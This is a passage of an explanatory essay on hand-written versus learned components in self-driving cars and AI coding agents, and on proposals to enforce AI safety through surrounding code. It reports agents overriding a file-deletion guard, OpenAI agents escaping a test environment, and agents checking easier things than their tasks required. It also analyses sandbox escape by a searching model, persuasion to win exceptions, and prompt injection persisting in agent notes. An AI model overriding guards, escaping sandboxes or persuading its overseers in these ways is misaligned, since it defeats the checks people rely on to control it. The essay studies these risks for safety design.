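If the trained network that produces the object list O misses a cyclist, a path through the cyclist passes the collision check. Code can guarantee limits on the car's own speed and steering much more easily, because measuring them doesn't require recognising anything in the street.

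### The dispute over end-to-end learning

Elluswamy set out Tesla's case for end-to-end AI in a 2025 post, reported in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* and partly reproduced on qwagrox's blog. He concedes that modular systems may be easier to develop and debug at first, but argues that human values are very hard to write as code and that nobody can define a clean boundary between perception, prediction and planning.

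When a delivery van blocks the lane, a self-driving car can wait or cross a solid line to pass. The right choice depends on oncoming traffic, visibility and how long the van is likely to stay. A hand-written rule for each combination would soon conflict with other rules, but a network can learn from thousands of drivers who faced similar choices.

The Tempe crash illustrates the problem at the boundary between learned perception and hand-written planning. Uber's planner received a label for the object, but it needed the information that something was crossing the road. End-to-end training adjusts perception according to how well the car drives, which pushes the network to pass on whatever information the planner needs. Developers building agents on language models give similar reasons for replacing written parts with learned ones.

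The crash also supports Waymo's side. Investigators could read the rule that discarded earlier positions, and Uber could change it. In a single network, the same fault might be spread over millions of weights. Engineers could add training examples of people pushing bicycles and test the result, but they could not point to a corrected line of code, and retraining might alter the car's behaviour in other situations.

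Waymo's software chief, Srikanth Thirumalai, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that the company tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they did not meet its safety standard at the scale at which it operates. Axios points out that this argument suits Waymo's business, because demanding standards favour a company with 15 years of testing. Tesla has the opposite interest, since it has promised investors that existing cars will become robotaxis through software.

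Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that both sides exaggerate the difference. In the article, Waymo researcher Dragomir Anguelov explains that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, which can also be used for a system with several modules. Waymo's system is trained this way. Wayve, a British company that promotes a single network, includes a "safety expert sub-system" in its own diagram, though it is unclear what this does.

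There is still disagreement about whether a company needs separate, inspectable parts to show that its cars are safe. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, calls a single network easy to start with but "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. With separate parts, engineers can test perception by itself by comparing the objects it detects with those actually present. They can still measure crashes and near misses with a single network, but rare failures take an enormous number of miles to appear.

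Safety records don't show how much the validation layer contributes to safety. Waymo claims more than a tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers, but that is evidence for its whole operation. Comparing Waymo with Tesla doesn't isolate the layer either, because Waymo's cars also have lidar, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla's rely on cameras and, in most cases, a supervising driver. A test equivalent to a scaffold swap would run the same Waymo planner in simulation, with and without the validation layer, and count the collisions. Neither of Waymo's posts reports such a test.

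### What recalls have changed

Recalls offer some evidence about which parts of a self-driving system companies change when a car drives unsafely. In the United States, a recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, and for software the remedy is usually an update.

In April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* reports that the software recognised the hazard and slowed the car but did not stop it. The system therefore detected the hazard correctly but responded to it wrongly. Waymo first tightened weather restrictions and changed its maps, both on the same day, while it worked on a lasting fix, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*.

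Waymo responded similarly after its cars entered closed construction zones on freeways at least 13 times. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* describes the June recall of 3,871 vehicles, during which the company kept its cars off freeways. This restriction resembles taking a tool away from an agent. It works even if the planner is no better at recognising a closed lane, but it also prevents passengers from taking safe freeway trips.

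After the cars returned to freeways, there were 11 more closed-lane incidents in October and early November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a secondhand account of the company's filings. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that California then barred Waymo from its freeways and the company stopped using freeways nationwide. Waymo filed another recall on 19 November, when the remedy was still unfinished.

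A second recall filed that day followed a crash in May. A police officer had signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer, and the car moved off and hit another vehicle. As in Tempe, the system received the information it needed but failed to use it a moment later. The public accounts do not show whether a learned component or a written rule was responsible. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November.

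Changes to driving behaviour have been harder to confirm than restrictions on where cars may go. Waymo updated its software in November 2025 to keep its cars from passing stopped school buses, and then filed a recall. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the Austin school district counted at least five violations after the company said it had fixed the problem. A year later, the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations came after the update.

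Tesla's main open case concerns what its cameras can detect. According to the Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026), NHTSA is examining nine crashes in fog, glare or similar conditions in which FSD did not recognise hazards or alert the driver quickly. The investigation could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles. Tesla says newer software would have prevented three of the nine crashes. A check on the planned path would add little protection in these conditions unless it used another sensor or could detect when the cameras were unreliable.

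FSD in customers' cars still depends on a driver who is ready to take over, as Uber's test car did. Tesla's Cybercab, which entered commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, has no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger who notices a hazard that the network has missed cannot take over the driving. NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla certified that the vehicle meets federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The audit does not cover how well the car drives.

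## Scaffolds written by models and models trained in scaffolds

Engineers who build a self-driving car decide which parts to write by hand and which to train. The written and trained parts are harder to separate in coding agents, because models now write much of the scaffold and developers train models on records of work done inside particular scaffolds.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged (accepted into its code base) in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic measured this itself, and the figure covers its code in general, not only its scaffolds. The share of code a model wrote is a poor guide to how any product behaves, but its growth makes "hand-written" an increasingly inaccurate name for ordinary software. People can still read this code, and it runs the same way whoever wrote it.

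### How an automated search works

Some researchers have automated the improvement of the scaffold itself. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, started with a scaffold that had a short prompt and one tool, the shell. They used GPT-5.4 in three roles: doing the tasks, reading the logs and editing the scaffold. The model's weights stayed fixed throughout. In outline, the search ran like this:

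```
repeat 10 times:
    run all 89 benchmark tasks twice in the current scaffold
    undo earlier edits whose predicted gains did not appear
    a model reads the logs and reports why attempts failed
    a model edits the scaffold and predicts which tasks will change
return the version with the highest score
```

One task was to rebuild a damaged database. In a failed attempt, the agent guessed the missing values from a pattern in the first five rows and checked only that the table had the right number of rows. The model reading the logs found that agents in other tasks had also tested something easier than what the task required. The editing model then added eight general rules to the prompt, including one to reproduce the real test before finishing. The agent had passed the database task in one of two attempts, and it passed both attempts in every later round.

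*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) used a similar loop but gave the editing model, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, every earlier version of the scaffold with its scores and logs. In the command-line search, the model read a median of 82 files per round. In a text classification test, the median scaffold reached 50.0% accuracy when the editing model could read the logs and 34.6% when it had only the code and scores.

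An earlier system went further by having the agent edit its own code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept an archive of agents, starting with one. In each round, the system picked a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. The parent read its own test logs, proposed a feature and programmed it into a copy of itself. Any copy that could still edit code joined the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent, because a later descendant might build on it. The agents could not edit the procedure that chose parents and maintained the archive.

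| Search | Model tested | Benchmark | Comparison | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% (starting agent) | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | o3-mini | Polyglot (coding in several languages) | 14.2% (starting agent) | 30.7% |
| Lin and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 69.7% (starting scaffold) | 77.0% |
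| Lee and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminal-Bench 2 | 74.7% (a leading scaffold built by people) | 76.4% |

The two Terminal-Bench results are weaker evidence than they appear. Lin and colleagues' gain amounts to 13 more successes in 178 attempts, and their final version is the best of ten measured on the same tasks that guided the search. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. Lee and colleagues also searched and tested on the same 89 tasks, and their lead of 1.7 percentage points is about one and a half tasks. Their text classification result is more convincing because it comes from examples kept out of the search. On those examples, the new scaffold scored 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for the best scaffold designed by people.

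### What carries over

Lin and colleagues' finished scaffold improved the scores of three models from other companies without any changes, which suggests that it had not merely adapted to one model's quirks. On the same 89 tasks, it raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 51.7% to 61.8%, Qwen 3.6 Plus from 56.2% to 62.5% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 36.5% to 41.6%.

The evolved scaffold brought almost no gain in success on other tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4 solved 75.2% of the tasks in the starting scaffold and 75.6% in the evolved one, a difference of two tasks in 500, but it used 12% fewer tokens in the evolved scaffold. Barbaste and colleagues give the evolved scaffold's score on SWE-bench Verified as 71.9%, which is Codex's score on Terminal-Bench 2 in the original paper. The edits therefore seem to suit this kind of command-line work, whichever model does it.

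Lee and colleagues used a search to find a scaffold for olympiad mathematics that looks up similar solved problems before the model answers. It raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which had not been used in the search. Most of that gain came from looking problems up, since standard keyword retrieval without any evolved rules gave 3.4 points.

### Which edits helped

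Lin and colleagues then put each part of the evolved scaffold separately into the starting scaffold. *Middleware* here means code that runs between the steps of the agent loop.

| Added to the starting scaffold | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | 75.3% | +5.6 |
| Tools | 73.0% | +3.3 |
| Middleware | 71.9% | +2.2 |
| System prompt | 67.4% | −2.3 |
| All four | 77.0% | +7.3 |

The three gains add up to 11.1 points, more than the full scaffold achieved. Several parts made the agent recheck its work, and with all of them installed it spent steps repeating checks.

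The researchers conclude that factual structure transfers between tasks and models while strategy written as prose does not. But long-term memory, the part that helped most, is also prose. It consists of 12 lessons about particular pitfalls, which the model reads and may ignore, whereas the system prompt contains 79 lines of general advice on how to work. The results fit a narrower conclusion, that specific advice helped and general advice did not, though the evidence even for this is limited because the system prompt's loss was only four attempts out of 178.

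Lee and colleagues had similar trouble with prompts. The first two versions in their search each combined a bug fix with new instructions about cleaning up, and scores fell by 5.6 and 6.7 points. The editing model's explanation was that the instructions had led agents to delete files they still needed. A later version kept the bug fixes but restored the old prompt, which reduced the loss to 1.1 points. The best version instead added about 80 lines of code that list the installed software and files before the agent's first step.

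### A rule that became a block

In the search by Lin and colleagues, one rule started as advice in the prompt and later became code. The prompt already advised against destroying finished work when the agent was given a task that required it to render an image and save it. In both attempts in one round, the agent produced a correct image, checked it and then deleted it while cleaning up.

The editing model added a guard to the shell tool. After a successful final check, the guard recorded which files the check had used and stopped later commands that would delete them. The image task then passed both times.

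However, the agent could override the guard by adding a marker to a command, so the protection still depended on the model's output. In a later task, the agent set up a working website, then used the marker to delete the page, reasoning that this left a clean repository for grading. The editing model then removed the override for deletions of protected files outside the temporary folder. In the next round, the agent passed the website task both times.

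The final version is much closer to enforcement, and it works the same way as if a person had written it. As with other checks on commands, a script could hide the deletion from it. The rule suits a benchmark, where nobody wants the result removed, but on a developer's own computer it could block a clean-up the developer had asked for.

### Model-written parts in products

Barbaste and colleagues also found model-written parts in finished products. OpenCode contains a model-generated table of about 130 commands that determines how much a user's approval covers. If the table sets the command's length at three words, a user who permanently approves `npm run test` approves only that script. At two words, the approval also covers `npm run deploy`, which might publish the product. Ordinary code applies the table, so it applies wrong entries as reliably as right ones. A person could read the whole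 table in about an hour.

The notes that an agent keeps in Codex work differently, because the agent reads them as text in later sessions. Agents can also write *skills*, which are files of instructions that a scaffold loads when they seem relevant. Nine of the eleven products support a common skill format, and Hermes has a loop for improving its own skills.

Notes and skills are requests that the developer did not write and may never read. If an agent wrongly records that a failing test is unimportant, it could skip the test for months. Prompt injection could also last longer. If an agent copies a hidden instruction from a web page into its notes, the instruction returns in later sessions, even if the agent never reopens the page.

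### Models trained inside a scaffold

Learned behaviour can also depend on the scaffold. Developers often train a model further on records of successful runs, which include the scaffold's tool names, message formats and error texts. Liu and Han cite *DCAS* (2026), a study by Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan in which models trained on one scaffold's records lost up to 29 points when moved to another. Models without that training varied far less between scaffolds.

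Training can also change the model while leaving the scaffold fixed. Li and colleagues describe Polar, a system that runs reinforcement learning through existing scaffolds without modifying them. It intercepts the calls to the model and reconstructs what the model read and wrote. For the same model, the gain ranged from 0.6 points in Qwen Code, the scaffold from the model's own developer, to 22.6 points in Codex. One likely reason for the difference is that the model was already adapted to Qwen Code, which left little room for improvement.

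These results make the scaffold swaps described earlier harder to interpret. A model may score low in a new scaffold because the scaffold is worse or because the model was not trained in it. But the large figures come from deliberate training on a narrow set of scaffolds, and finished commercial models are less predictable. In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Code was the best scaffold for Claude Opus 5 on two of three benchmarks, while Codex was never the best for GPT-6 Astra.

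Training a model in many scaffolds may reduce its dependence on any one of them. Li and colleagues cite work by Kim and others in which agents trained in a minimal scaffold did much worse when the tools changed. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models in many scaffolds and tested them in others. It reports that these models handled unfamiliar interfaces and recovered from errors better than models trained in a single scaffold.

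Some researchers use training to make the scaffold unnecessary. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) describes Harness-Zero, a method that trains the benefits of an improved scaffold into the model's weights and then removes that scaffold from the deployed system. The paper also reports that training a model on its own runs could make the scaffold removable, depending on the model's size.

Removing a guard from a scaffold could eliminate a guarantee without changing the benchmark score. Suppose a model trains for a long time in a scaffold that blocks it from deleting finished files. It may learn to leave those files alone, and its score may stay the same once the guard is gone. But the model could then still delete a finished file, because the scaffold no longer prevents it.

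In *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026), a single model edits its scaffold and solves tasks while training updates its weights. The model, which has 8 billion weights, performed about as well on text classification as the scaffolds from Lee and colleagues. If such a system improves, comparing its code before and after will miss any changes to its weights.

### Who wrote a rule and who checked it

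Authorship and enforcement are separate matters, and all four combinations exist:

| | Code outside the model applies it | The model reads it as text |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | The refund cap | The code freeze on Replit |
| A model wrote it | OpenCode's command table | Codex's memory notes |

A rule in the left column is just as binding when a model writes it as when a person does, even if nobody checks it. Developers check the rule to learn whether it does what they intended. The check can be a proof, as in Tether, or a person reading the code. Lee and colleagues point out that tailoring a scaffold to particular test questions is visible in its source code, whereas the same fault is not visible in a model's weights. They looked for such tailoring by hand and with automated text searches.

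Reading a scaffold's code takes time. The shell tool produced by Lin and colleagues' search is 1,364 lines long, and Liu and Han cite a count of more than two releases a day for popular scaffolds. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task. A person would have to review those changes during the task or after the new code had already run.

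An automated search relies mostly on its benchmark to check edits. In Lin and colleagues' search, the editing model had to predict the effects of each edit, and it was much better at predicting benefits than harm. It predicted about half of the tasks that an edit fixed, but only 5 of the 45 cases in which a task got worse. The next round of tests could catch the other 40 only because the benchmark contained those tasks.

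Some protections prevent accidents that rarely occur in a benchmark. Suppose a permission check prevents a serious accident in one task out of 10,000 but wrongly blocks legitimate work in one out of 100 (invented figures). In a round of 178 attempts, the check would prevent about 1.8 successes, while the chance of even one accident without it would be under 2%. Deleting the check therefore raises the expected score by about one percentage point. A search that keeps the highest-scoring version will tend to keep that deletion, and if nobody reads the edit, the product loses the protection.

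Developers can prevent this by placing some code where the editing model cannot change it. Lin and colleagues made the grading code, the logs and the model's settings read-only. They put other rules, such as the ban on task-specific code, in the editing model's prompt as instructions. *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) likewise prevents the editing model from changing the scorer and the resource limits, but lets it change the checks on the agent's actions.

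## Proposals to make safety a property of the system, not the model

Developers can prevent a model from editing grading code without knowing what edits it would have made. Some researchers want to apply this approach to AI safety in general. They accept that nobody can fully predict a model, and propose designing the surrounding system so that the model's failures do little harm. The best-known argument that this will fail starts from how companies make models.

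### Grown, not crafted

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make that argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Lawfare quotes their thesis that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence with methods like today's, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". In an interview with Persuasion, Soares defines superintelligence as an AI better than the best human at every mental task.

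In their view, one main source of danger is that AI systems are "grown, not crafted". Engineers arrange billions of numbers and write a procedure, called gradient descent, that automatically adjusts them in small steps to improve the outputs. The engineers do not choose the resulting numbers. *Why does gradient descent matter?*, part of the book's online supplement, explains that experts know a great deal about the process of growing an AI but very little about how the resulting AI works inside. Some engineers take offence at the claim that nobody understands AI because they think it refers to the process.

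The next step in the argument is that many different settings of the weights can produce good outputs on the training examples but different behavior elsewhere. Engineers can't tell from the weights which kind they have, so they can't predict what the model will do in unfamiliar situations or what goals it would pursue there. A company can usually fix a fault in today's products after it appears, but Soares argues in the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025) that developers would get no second attempt with superintelligence.

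All of this concerns the model, but people use models inside systems. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "downstream" safety to mean what safety engineers traditionally assess, which is the safety of a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on certain roads at certain speeds. "Upstream" safety concerns the model apart from any particular use, for example whether it can evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. Yudkowsky and Soares predict a downstream disaster because of what people don't know about the models themselves. Their critics reply that good downstream engineering can make up for that ignorance.

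The blog post *AI Safety Is a Category Error* gives a simple example of this reply. If a system can only output "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", it doesn't matter how smart the model is or what it is "thinking". The example passes the worst-case test for enforcement, but the guarantee covers only the labels, and the post notes that the risk depends on what people use them for. For example, Claude Code's first-stage classifier also answers yes or no, and a wrong yes can lead to someone's files being deleted.

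### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to picturing advanced AI as a single mind that pursues its own goals. He proposed "comprehensive AI services", a collection of systems that together could do almost any task, including developing new services. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines such a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. This contrasts with an agent that pursues open-ended goals indefinitely.

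Language translation is one of Drexler's examples. A system could use broad knowledge of the world to translate far better than any person and still do nothing but translate. Drexler applies the same reasoning to AI research. If specialised services each do part of that work, AI can speed up its own development without any single system rewriting itself.

Drexler accepts that deep learning may remain opaque. He places controls at the boundaries between services to limit the information and resources each one receives. For example, code can restrict a translation service to one document and ten seconds of computing time, with no network connection and no memory of earlier jobs. These limits do not ensure that the translation is accurate, which a lawyer relying on it also needs. If the next service signs contracts automatically, it receives a mistranslated clause through the same channel as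 a correct one.

Another service could check the translation, but this works only if the models fail in different ways and do not collude through the text they exchange. Drexler argues that designers can readily prevent collusion. It is harder to assume that the models will fail differently, now that companies use one general model for many tasks. A translator and its checker may be the same weights with different prompts, so they may misread the same clause. In *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler revisited his proposal in light of large language models and still described general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services.

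His 2019 report also concedes that the approach would "mitigate" but "not solve" the problem of controlling general agents, and that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in a collection of services need further study. Such behaviour is easy to produce, since the few lines of code in an agent loop can turn a service that only returns text into an agent.

### Conjecture's small black boxes

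The AI company Conjecture agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that developers grow models rather than design them. Its 2023 Cognitive Emulation proposal therefore uses ordinary code wherever possible and learned components only for what code cannot do. The system as a whole imitates human reasoning so that people can follow and audit its steps.

Conjecture's later roadmap takes inspiration from Voyager, a research system in which GPT-4 played the video game Minecraft. The model wrote short JavaScript programs, such as one for crafting a chest, and later programs could reuse earlier ones. Voyager stored what it learned as a library of code that people can read. But the library filled up with programs such as `catchFiveFishSafely` and `mineFiveCoalOresV2`, where a good programmer would have written general functions for fishing and mining. A library with thousands of such programs would be hard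 to read, even though each program is easy to read on its own.

If the approach works, people can check each step and know the limits of what the whole system can do. This requires the learned components to be predictable on the small steps they handle and capable enough for those steps to add up to useful work.

Conjecture does not think current training methods provide that predictability. Its long-term idea is an "empty" language model that learns patterns without facts. Developers would then add facts one at a time and check what the model concludes from each. The company considered this too expensive to build and worked on fine-tuning existing models instead.

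Critics of the roadmap object that developers often give up legibility to gain capability, and that a competitor could build a dangerous system while others were still working on a legible one. Conjecture regards this as a problem for governments, and wants regulation to stop anyone from building superintelligence. It presents its approach as a way to get useful AI below that level, so it does not claim that good architecture would make an arbitrarily capable model safe.

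### Misuse and missing context

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that a model often lacks the information it would need to behave safely. Their main example is a phishing email, which may tell an employee about an urgent deadline and include a link. The text is ordinary, and the malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never receives. A model would therefore have to refuse every request for an email to be sure of never writing a phishing email.

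They make the same point about disinformation. Even if a model never wrote anything false, someone could use it to summarise real news stories and then add misleading context. They cite research which found that true but misleading information on social media contributed 50 times as much to vaccine hesitancy as false information did.

Narayanan and Kapoor place the main defences outside the model, in tools such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. They also recommend that companies monitor accounts for misuse, since a user's purpose is easier to judge from hundreds of requests than from one. These defences reduce harm but do not eliminate it, because a scanner that catches most phishing emails still misses some. They also have to keep up with the abilities that new models give attackers, so Narayanan and Kapoor want testers to measure those abilities early.

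Their argument is narrower than their title, because they limit it mainly to misuse and think it applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection. They also make exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, which models should refuse to produce.

A direct reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket claims either way are unhelpful. The coding agents described earlier fit this view, since they rely on the model and its provider to refuse harmful requests.

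It also matters who designs the system, because an attacker can carefully design one for misuse. An attacker who automates phishing, for example, writes the scaffold that finds the targets, requests the emails from the model and uses the stolen passwords. The harmful purpose may appear only in that code.

### Controls for "normal technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor extend their argument to misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against the intentions of its developer or user. They reject both relying on the model's own judgment and having a person approve every action. If a person must approve every action, they expect that in most settings the person will approve without real scrutiny or the product will lose to a less safe competitor. Anthropic's study of paid testers later supported the first prediction.

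They prefer methods from safety engineering and computer security, including:

- *Least privilege* gives each system only the access it needs for its task.
- *Circuit breakers* stop operations automatically when a measurement passes a set threshold.
- *Fail-safes* put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, for instance through a hard-coded action.
- *Reversible actions* let people undo what a system has done.

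Least privilege can provide strict guarantees, but a circuit breaker can enforce limits only on what its sensors can measure, and an undo function helps only if someone notices the damage in time. A moving car has no safe state it can reach instantly, as the Tempe crash showed.

The essay's optimism depends on several assumptions about the models. One is that AI will not become much more capable than people who have AI to help them. Another is that it will not become superhuman at persuading people to act against their own interests. That assumption matters because many controls let a person approve exceptions, and a sufficiently persuasive model could get that approval without defeating any software safeguards.

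Narayanan and Kapoor also assume that bad behaviour will show up while the stakes are low. In their example, someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If the robot ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, its owners shut it down and redesign it long before anyone puts it in charge of something important. This is a good reason to expect companies to catch clumsy failures, but the same process would not catch a model that behaves well in tests and differently once it has more power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem and expect developers to detect it by examining the models' internals and using other AI systems.

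### Who uses the controls

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, doubts that people will wait for careful controls. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that tools for decisions such as criminal risk prediction still mostly use decades-old statistics, partly for safety reasons. The group's 2025 reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that the least cautious users determine how quickly AI is adopted, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. A hospital can surround its official prediction tool with checks, but those checks don't cover a doctor who types a treatment plan into a general chatbot.

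The group also cites Grok's "MechaHitler" posts as a case where a company released an untested update and millions of people kept using the product afterward. The example supports the point about haste, but according to xAI the fault was in the scaffold, so hand-written layers also need testing before release.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets and regulation to correct such carelessness over time, as they did with self-driving cars. Waymo, which they credit with a strong safety culture, became the leader, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence and was due to close. They concede that social media went differently, because it was much harder to trace harm to a particular product. Harm from an agent that slowly makes a code base less secure would also be hard to trace, unlike the database deletion by Replit's agent.

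### A model that looks for gaps

The AI Futures Project agrees that controls outside the model are valuable, especially while AI is close to human level, because they give people time to find better solutions. It accepts that they might work indefinitely if AI stayed weak and did little on its own initiative. It objects to relying on them for much more capable systems, and illustrates the objection with a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, in which ordinary precautions such as a good password protect people from ordinary criminals but not from Mossad, Israel's intelligence service.

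An intelligence agency with excellent computer security still checks whether its employees are foreign spies, because their work requires access to secrets. A useful AI agent also needs access, and restricting that access further makes the agent less useful. The analogy is weaker where access can be kept narrow, because even a talented spy has little to pass on if they never enter the building or receive documents.

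Even a hostile and very capable model cannot break a property that passes the worst-case test. But developers may wrongly believe their code passes.

Suppose a sandbox has one flaw, which only an unusual series of commands can exploit. A model that makes ordinary mistakes produces that series in one run out of a billion (the figures here are invented). With 10 million runs a year, the developer can expect one escape per century and may reasonably think the sandbox is secure. A model that searches for ways around obstacles might find the flaw in one run out of 10,000, which would mean 1,000 escapes a year through the same code. A sandbox's safety record with weaker models is therefore poor evidence of how safe it will be with a stronger one. In July 2026, OpenAI agents got out of their test environment, which shows that such flaws exist in practice.

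*AI as Normal Technology* partly answers this by arguing that defenders can use capable AI too. Google, for example, has added language models to its tools for finding security flaws in open-source software. A developer who finds the sandbox's flaw before release can remove it for every later model. But the developer has to find every serious flaw, because the agent needs only one. *AI is not normal technology* objects more generally that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, this doesn't show that AI will continue to resemble earlier technologies.

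### Competition from agents and learned methods

Restrictions also have to survive commercial pressure. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that AIs limited to answering questions, with people carrying out the actions, would lose out to agents for two reasons. Agents are more useful economically, because nobody has to wait for a person to act. They can also become more intelligent, because their actions can include choosing which data to learn from, which tools to use and how long to think.

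Drexler takes the opposite view, that general agents "offer no compelling value" compared with a collection of services. This may be true for a company that wants a translation or a circuit design, but it is less convincing for someone who wants a system to earn money by any means it can find, with as little supervision as possible.

The products described earlier support Gwern's argument about the demand for agents. Coding agents act in a loop because users want finished work, and many Claude Code sessions skipped nearly all permission checks. But an agent can also act freely inside enforced limits, as Codex does in its sandbox, so it may outperform a question-answering tool without needing unlimited access.

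Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) raises a different problem for hand-built structure. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods that use more computing power eventually outperform methods built on human knowledge by a wide margin. In chess, Go and speech recognition, coding in researchers' expertise helped at first, but search and learning at a larger scale later did better. Tesla followed the same pattern when it replaced its hand-written driving code. If this pattern continues, models that work out their own reasoning steps will outperform Conjecture's hand-written ones.

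Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the lesson applies to AI methods and has never been close to true of product development. Social media feeds rely on increasingly general models, but companies still write on the order of a million lines of code by hand for the business rules, the user interface and other parts.

Both claims can be true because scaffold code has different purposes. Code that helps the model do the task, such as a fixed series of planning stages, may disappear as models learn to do that work themselves. Learning does not replace a spending cap, which is meant to hold even when the model is wrong. But such limits can also block legitimate tasks, as CaMeL's policies did, which gives a company that competes on completed tasks a reason to switch them off.

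### Two inferences that need another premise

The million lines behind a social media feed could lead someone to conclude that people designed what the feed shows. The estimate that only 1.6% of Claude Code is "AI decision logic" invites the same conclusion about that product. The inference leaves something out:

```
given:      people wrote most of the product's code
missing:    that code determines the behaviour,
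            whatever the model outputs
concluded:  people designed the behaviour
```

The missing premise is false for the feed, because a learned model ranks the posts. It is also false for any agent that runs whatever command the model emits, however much interface code surrounds that step. The premise has to hold for the particular behaviour, and the proportion of hand-written code in the system is not evidence that it does.

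Written code can produce behaviour that nobody intended, so "designed" can be the wrong word even for behaviour that the code determines. Uber's engineers did not intend their path prediction rules to lose track of a pedestrian. Conjecture retells a former Oracle employee's account of a database with millions of lines of code and thousands of interacting settings. Nobody understood all of it, so programmers ran millions of tests to find out what a small change had done.

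The opposite inference starts from the model:

```
given:      nobody can predict what the model will output
missing:    every property of the system depends on
            what the model outputs
concluded:  nothing about the system is guaranteed
```

This missing premise is also false. The refund assistant's cap holds no matter how unpredictable the model is, and CaMeL's design shows that such limits can also restrict where private data goes.

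Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires only the weaker claim that the limits people can enforce on a very capable system while keeping it useful will not be enough to prevent a catastrophe. This claim is much harder to refute, because the useful output and the harmful output may go through the same channel.

Suppose a company runs a superhuman model that designs medicines, and the scaffold only lets it print one molecule a day. Code can enforce that limit perfectly, but it cannot determine whether the molecule is safe to swallow. Clinical trials provide a downstream check of the kind that Narayanan and Kapoor favour. They can catch harm that appears during the trial, but a model with harmful goals could design a molecule whose effects appear years later. The company could restore the guarantee by limiting the output to medicines that people have already used safely for decades, but then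 it would have no reason to run the model.
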